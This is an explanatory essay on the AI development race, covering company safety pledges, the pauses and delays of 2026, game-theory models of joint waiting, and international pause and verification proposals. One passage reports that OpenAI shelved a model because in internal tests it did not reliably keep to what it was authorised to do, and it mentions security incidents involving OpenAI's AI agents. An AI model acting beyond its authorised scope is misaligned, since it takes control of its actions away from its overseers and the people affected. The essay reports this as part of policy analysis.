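In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that came close to building human-level AI first, provided that the project shared its values and took safety seriously. The charter suggested that this might apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If two developers made and kept such a promise, the one behind would help the one in front, and neither would need to neglect safety to win.

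But OpenAI itself would decide whether another project was careful enough to deserve the help its charter promises. It has kept competing with Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and presents itself as unusually concerned with safety. OpenAI could say that Anthropic was not close enough to success, or not ahead, so this does not prove a breach of the charter, but it shows how easily a company can find that the condition for helping a rival is not met.

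Later safety policies mostly set out what a developer may do if a rival is careless. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's pledge to pause already let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version relaxed this condition considerably. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, has had a similar clause since 2025. If another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own, but it must announce the change and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

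| Policy | What the developer would do | What it would have to believe about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Stop competing and help | A careful project with good values is close to success |
| Anthropic's policy, first version (2023) | Loosen its restrictions | A clearly bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe |
| Anthropic's policy, second version (2024) | Lower its safeguards | Another developer has passed a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards |
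| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Adjust its safeguards | Another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 (2026) | Delay until it can make its case or match its rivals | No competitor is close, or all close competitors can make a strong case for safety |

A developer biased in its own favour would rarely help a rival or delay, because the conditions for doing so mostly require it to think well of its competitors. It would more often lower its safeguards, since a poor opinion of just one competitor is enough to justify that. OpenAI's 2025 clause is less vulnerable to this bias than the others, because outsiders can see whether a rival has released a system and can test it. But a clause that applies only after a rival's release would not help if the rival's first launch had already decided the outcome.

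### The delays of 2026

In August and September 2026, three leading developers held back some of their work. OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks after a security incident involving its AI agents, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it disclosed further incidents and then announced a wider pause in training its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that this pause would last until the company was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

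In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to the Indian news site ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, though he did not say that the whole industry needed to slow down.

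Competitors kept releasing models. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, a few days before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after that news, with access restricted at first.

The short pauses seem to have done the companies little harm. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model at the time, on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run. Anthropic released a new model the day after it announced its own pause. But companies probably find it easiest to pause when they have the least to lose, and nobody knows what they would have released without the interruptions. Several of the pauses affected training or testing rather than the launch of a finished system. The shelved release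 of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to a delayed launch.

None of this shows how much a developer could lose by waiting if the first launch decided the future. These models could not settle the race, so a company that fell behind risked losing customers and prestige, and it could catch up with its next release. If a rival might launch something irreversible, a developer could lose far more by waiting the same few weeks.

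The delays are some evidence of how well developers can predict one another. Other developers kept releasing models, which fits Karnofsky's claim that many companies do not want to slow down, but OpenAI and Meta each held back a model because of safety concerns. Each acted on problems with its own systems, which is weaker evidence that it would wait for the sake of everyone else. Still, a competitor that had rushed out its own system in September because it was sure OpenAI would release GPT-6.1 Astra in October regardless of the test results would have taken the extra risk unnecessarily.

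## Would waiting together remove the dilemma?

A developer that says "either we launch or our rival does" leaves out the possibility that both wait. In the company's case this would be the best outcome, because after a year of safety work it could launch at a 10% risk instead of 20%. But the company cannot bring this about alone, so it and its rival each have to judge what the other will do.

### The assurance game

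Suppose two developers are equally capable and careful. (The figures are again invented.) If both wait until they finish their safety work, the risk of existential catastrophe is 5%. If both race, it is 30%. If one races while the other waits, it is 40%, because nobody else has a system strong enough to contain the racer's mistakes.

| | The other waits | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This developer waits | 5% | 40% |
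| This developer races | 40% | 30% |

Each developer does best by doing whatever the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Waiting together is stable because neither developer would gain by switching to a race, but racing together is stable too.

If the other developer waits with probability w, waiting carries a risk of 0.05w + 0.4(1 − w) and racing carries a risk of 0.4w + 0.3(1 − w). Waiting is safer when w is above 0.1/0.45, or about 22%, so a developer doesn't need to trust its rival very much for waiting to be the safer choice. A developer that has no idea what the other will do, and so puts w at 50%, faces a 22.5% risk by waiting and a 35% risk by racing.

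The threshold rises if waiting alone is more dangerous. If a lone racer posed a 60% risk, the threshold would be 35%. If a lone racer were no more dangerous than two racers, waiting would never be the worse choice.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, gives a similar example in his essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. A country thinks the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the competitor is certain to rush, the country has a strong case for rushing too. If the competitor holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. Carlsmith warns that countries that assume the other side will defect may cause it to do so.

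### When winning is worth something

These developers care only about avoiding catastrophe, so they don't care who wins. Real companies also want profits, and governments want power. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* compares building nuclear weapons with using them to show how such gains change the game. Suppose that building them costs a country 1, and that a country which has them while its opponent does not can take 2 from it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by building whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither built. Using the weapons is more like a stag hunt, because a country that expects its opponent not to use them doesn't want to start a war that would destroy both.

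An AI race can be either kind of game, depending on how much the developers want to win. Suppose a developer values a catastrophe at 0, a good future in which its rival won at 1, and a good future in which it won at 1 + g. If both wait or both race, each has an even chance of winning. Each payoff below is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the expected value of the future if catastrophe is avoided.

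| Prize (g) | Both wait | Race alone | Both race | Wait alone | Waiting is better if the chance that the other waits is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.425 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 0.60 | 67% |
| 3 | 2.375 | 2.40 | 1.75 | 0.60 | never |

A developer that values its own victory twice as highly as its rival's is still in an assurance game, but it should now wait only if it is fairly confident that the rival will too. Once the prize exceeds 2.8, racing is better whatever the rival does, even though both developers would rather both wait than both race. A prize of 2.8 corresponds to an enmity of about 0.74 in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

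These numbers apply only if developers who wait together still share the prize. If both waited and neither got anything extra, a developer would be tempted to race against a waiting rival for a prize of only 0.6. An agreement to share the benefits of AI can therefore make joint delay easier to sustain.

The size of the prize also determines whether a promise to wait is believable. With no prize, even a developer that intends to race would rather its rival raced too, because the risk is then 30% instead of 40%, so it has no reason to lie. If the prize is above 0.4, a developer that intends to race gains by persuading its rival to wait, so the rival will want more than a promise.

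Inspections can supply this by sometimes revealing cheating early enough for the rival to join the race on equal terms. With a prize of 3, a 4% chance of such early discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive, because cheating gains little to begin with. With a prize of 10, the chance has to be about 38%.

Promises and inspections won't persuade a developer to wait if it doesn't believe in the danger. If it thinks all the risks in the table are zero, it will race whatever the others do and see nothing to gain from a joint slowdown. Carlsmith, following Karnofsky, says this is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides at least want an agreement. Such a developer would wait only if it saw better evidence of the danger or a law required it to.

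### The case for restraint

Carlsmith mainly argues that making AI safe takes time, and that without enough time before each new stage, developers will eventually build something that kills or disempowers everyone. Some people accept that there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by slowing down, yet oppose slowing down. In those scenarios, he says, "our plan is to die". He wants governments and companies to start building the ability to slow AI development, even if nobody needs to use it yet.

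That is a good argument for having the option, but whether to use it depends on how fast the risk falls. Carlsmith compares yearly rates much as Binder does. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, he thinks a perfectly coordinated delay would be worth continuing as long as each year removed more than about 0.1 percentage points of risk from AI. For people now alive, the threshold is closer to 0.75 points, because about 0.75% of them die each year. He considers Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% too high. Bostrom's figure averages over whole lifetimes, so Carlsmith's better estimates how many people would die during a short pause.

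He expects safety work to clear this bar easily for at least a few years. But he criticises campaigners who would pause over a 1% risk without asking how quickly it was falling, or who would lift a pause only after a formal proof of safety.

A front-runner can use its lead to slow down on its own, but if everyone is racing, that may not gain much time. Carlsmith is more hopeful about national law. A company would have to convince a neutral regulator that its next step was safe, as an aircraft maker does now. It could still compete with other companies and keep its secrets from them. He would apply such checks at every new level of capability, rather than pausing once and then letting the race resume.

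### Checking that everyone has stopped

Countries have no regulator they all trust, so each needs a way to see what the others are doing. Carlsmith would start with computing power. Training a leading AI model requires thousands of specialised chips, whose production depends on a few suppliers such as ASML, a Dutch company that builds chip-making machines, and TSMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Inspectors could visit data centres, and chips could report their location or limit how fast they run. If a country expelled the inspectors, the others might have to threaten a cyberattack or an air strike. Carlsmith suggests that the parties could deliberately put approved data centres in places that are easy to attack.

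Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, work out a much stricter plan. They belong to MIRI, and they want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while people keep using today's AI. The main rules are:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many.
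- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 top-end chips (of the H100 type, worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility.
- Researchers may not work on better training methods that lead towards superintelligence, or on anything that would make the agreement harder to verify.

Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitors. The United States and China could also check each other independently. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would work technically if governments adopted it today, but they admit the political will does not exist. They also concede that the plan would give up America's lead and risk leaking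 secrets.

Better algorithms are the weak point of any plan based on chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. To keep capabilities level, the coalition would have to cut its limit of 10²⁴ to about 10²² within the same four and a half years, and would then be banning all the training runs that it had originally allowed with approval and monitoring. (Progress would probably slow during a halt, since researchers need chips for their experiments.)

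This is why Scher and colleagues restrict research as well as chips. But a few researchers with notebooks are much harder to detect than a data centre, and Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule out all secret research frightening in itself. He concludes that controls on chips could reliably gain a few years but probably not decades, and he expects those few years to be the most valuable for safety work.

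How long a pause needs to last depends on how the safety problem can be solved. Carlsmith wants researchers to use the pause to study real AI systems, with AI doing much of the work. Yudkowsky and Soares think people must first become more intelligent. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on changes to the biological brain. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the pause must last much longer than chip controls alone can guarantee.

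### How a pause can backfire

Several of the dangers on Bostrom's list arise even if every government that signs an agreement means well. The most familiar is that the work moves to less careful developers, either underground or in countries that refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, a third country might reach the same point in a couple of years.

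They reply that these two countries together could draw in or suppress almost everyone else by offering access to AI infrastructure and threatening sanctions. A pause by the leaders may also slow the followers, who would have no new models to copy. Neither reply rules out the danger, but both suggest that outsiders would undermine a broad pause much more slowly than a narrow one.

A pause that exempts national security risks militarising AI. Bostrom fears that AI work would move from companies to the armed forces, which would put more effort into destructive uses and face less public scrutiny. The armed forces might also be worse at making the systems safe, and a small group could use the systems to seize power. Bostrom agrees that a verified international ban with no exemptions might avoid this problem, but armies are the institutions least likely to welcome foreign inspectors. Carlsmith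 points out that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite the convention against such weapons, which had no effective means of verification. This precedent supports both Bostrom's worry about secret military work and the case for insisting on inspections from the start.

A pause may also end with a sudden jump. If companies stop training large models but chips and algorithms keep improving, the first developers to resume can advance several steps at once. Suppose a pause lasts two years and algorithms keep improving at the rate Carlsmith cites. Each chip will then do the work of eight. If the stock of chips has meanwhile grown fourfold, the next model could have 32 times the effective computing power of the last. People would have had no chance to get used to the models in between or learn from their failures.

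The 32-fold increase would have happened without the pause, but in smaller steps. So the pause does not make the more powerful system arrive sooner, and it gives researchers two extra years to prepare. Governments could also restrict chip production and research during the pause, then raise the limit on training gradually. This works if the pause ends by agreement. If it ends because one side walks out, the jump comes during a race, which could be worse than never having paused. There is no direct evidence on how likely that is, since no country has paused frontier AI and then resumed.

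Finally, the system that enforces the pause may remain after the pause is no longer needed. Bostrom warns that a strong control apparatus could push the world toward totalitarianism, and Carlsmith calls the concentration of power his most salient concern about restraint. Governments able to find every hidden chip and watch every AI researcher could use those abilities for other purposes. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight between independent bodies and setting an expiry date for their powers. Those powers may expire before the AI is safe, so a term renewable by public vote seems better than a fixed end date.

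Defenders of a pause can also point out that racing concentrates power, since whoever controlled the first superintelligence might not need inspectors to dominate everyone else. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would carry less risk of authoritarian rule than the present course. That is plausible if the system only counts chips, but much less clear if it polices research worldwide for decades.

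### One government or many?

A moratorium by a single government is easier to set up than an international ban, because the government already has courts and police. It can stop all the companies on its territory at once, so none loses its place to a domestic competitor. But it doesn't stop foreign rivals, and Bostrom thinks it makes militarisation more likely. In theory, he would prefer a rule that allowed a launch once a system met a safety standard, but he doubts officials could write the standard precisely enough. Carlsmith is more confident, because regulators already judge complicated safety arguments for nuclear power stations and aircraft.

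An international ban covers foreign rivals and can include their armies. Its main weakness is that it would be hard to end well. If an American company wanted permission for its next model, it would have to show its methods to a body that included Chinese experts, and the American government would assume the secrets would leak. Carlsmith thinks this could prevent rival countries from agreeing on how to restart, even if they could agree to stop. A ban that nobody can safely lift is also the kind most likely to cause the permanent stagnation discussed earlier.

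Bostrom describes a more modest possibility if American and Chinese projects are level as dangerous systems approach. Neither could then pause alone without falling behind, but both might suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. Neither side would have to reveal its methods, and the pause would be too short for algorithmic progress to undermine it. It would also give the company in the earlier examples most of what it needs, since the first months of safety work may be the most productive.

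### Where coordination stood in December 2026

Developers began to call for a joint slowdown in September. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles to going further, including the profit motive, foreign competition and opposition from President Trump.

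On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

Amodei published a second part on 30 November, arguing that only a law could make every company comply. He proposed independent audits, a government power to block training or releases, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. Since the pause would apply to every American developer, none would fall behind another by pausing. One pause would also be shorter than the average seven-month gap that Epoch AI measured between American and Chinese models. Three in a row would last six to nine months and might close the gap, unless China adopted the same rule.

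On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and said companies should prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

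David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that these companies could absorb the fixed costs, but businesses with many small custom models could not. A law could address much of this objection by covering only models above a certain size, although small models that anyone can download and modify carry risks of their own.

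The American and Chinese governments have agreed to hold talks on AI. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the first meeting would take place by November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

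Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to China's state news agency, Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). But at a summit that day, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, but they had not resolved their dispute over advanced chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

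| Step | What it covers | Does it oblige anyone to wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' statements, September | A slower pace, outside evaluators | No |
| White House accord, 29 September | Companies policing themselves | No, it is voluntary |
| US–China dialogue | Testing methods, warnings of incidents | No |
| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, 19 November | Human involvement in military decisions | No |
| Anthropic's training delay | One company's next model | Only by its own choice |
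| Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals, 30 November | Audits, pauses, limits on capability | Not unless they become law or a binding agreement |

The statements still help in an assurance game, because they give each developer some reason to think the others might wait. But they come from companies with a great deal to gain. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before Amodei's second essay. With so much money at stake, a rival would want inspections as well as public statements. The warning channel between Washington and Beijing could help build trust, but it would not show either government what the other was training in secret.

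Companies that try to arrange a delay among themselves may also break the law. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, reported that American competition lawyers feared a collective slowdown could count as illegal collusion. Two days later, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described a suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. A legal duty to wait would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. It would also be binding, unlike their promises to slow down.
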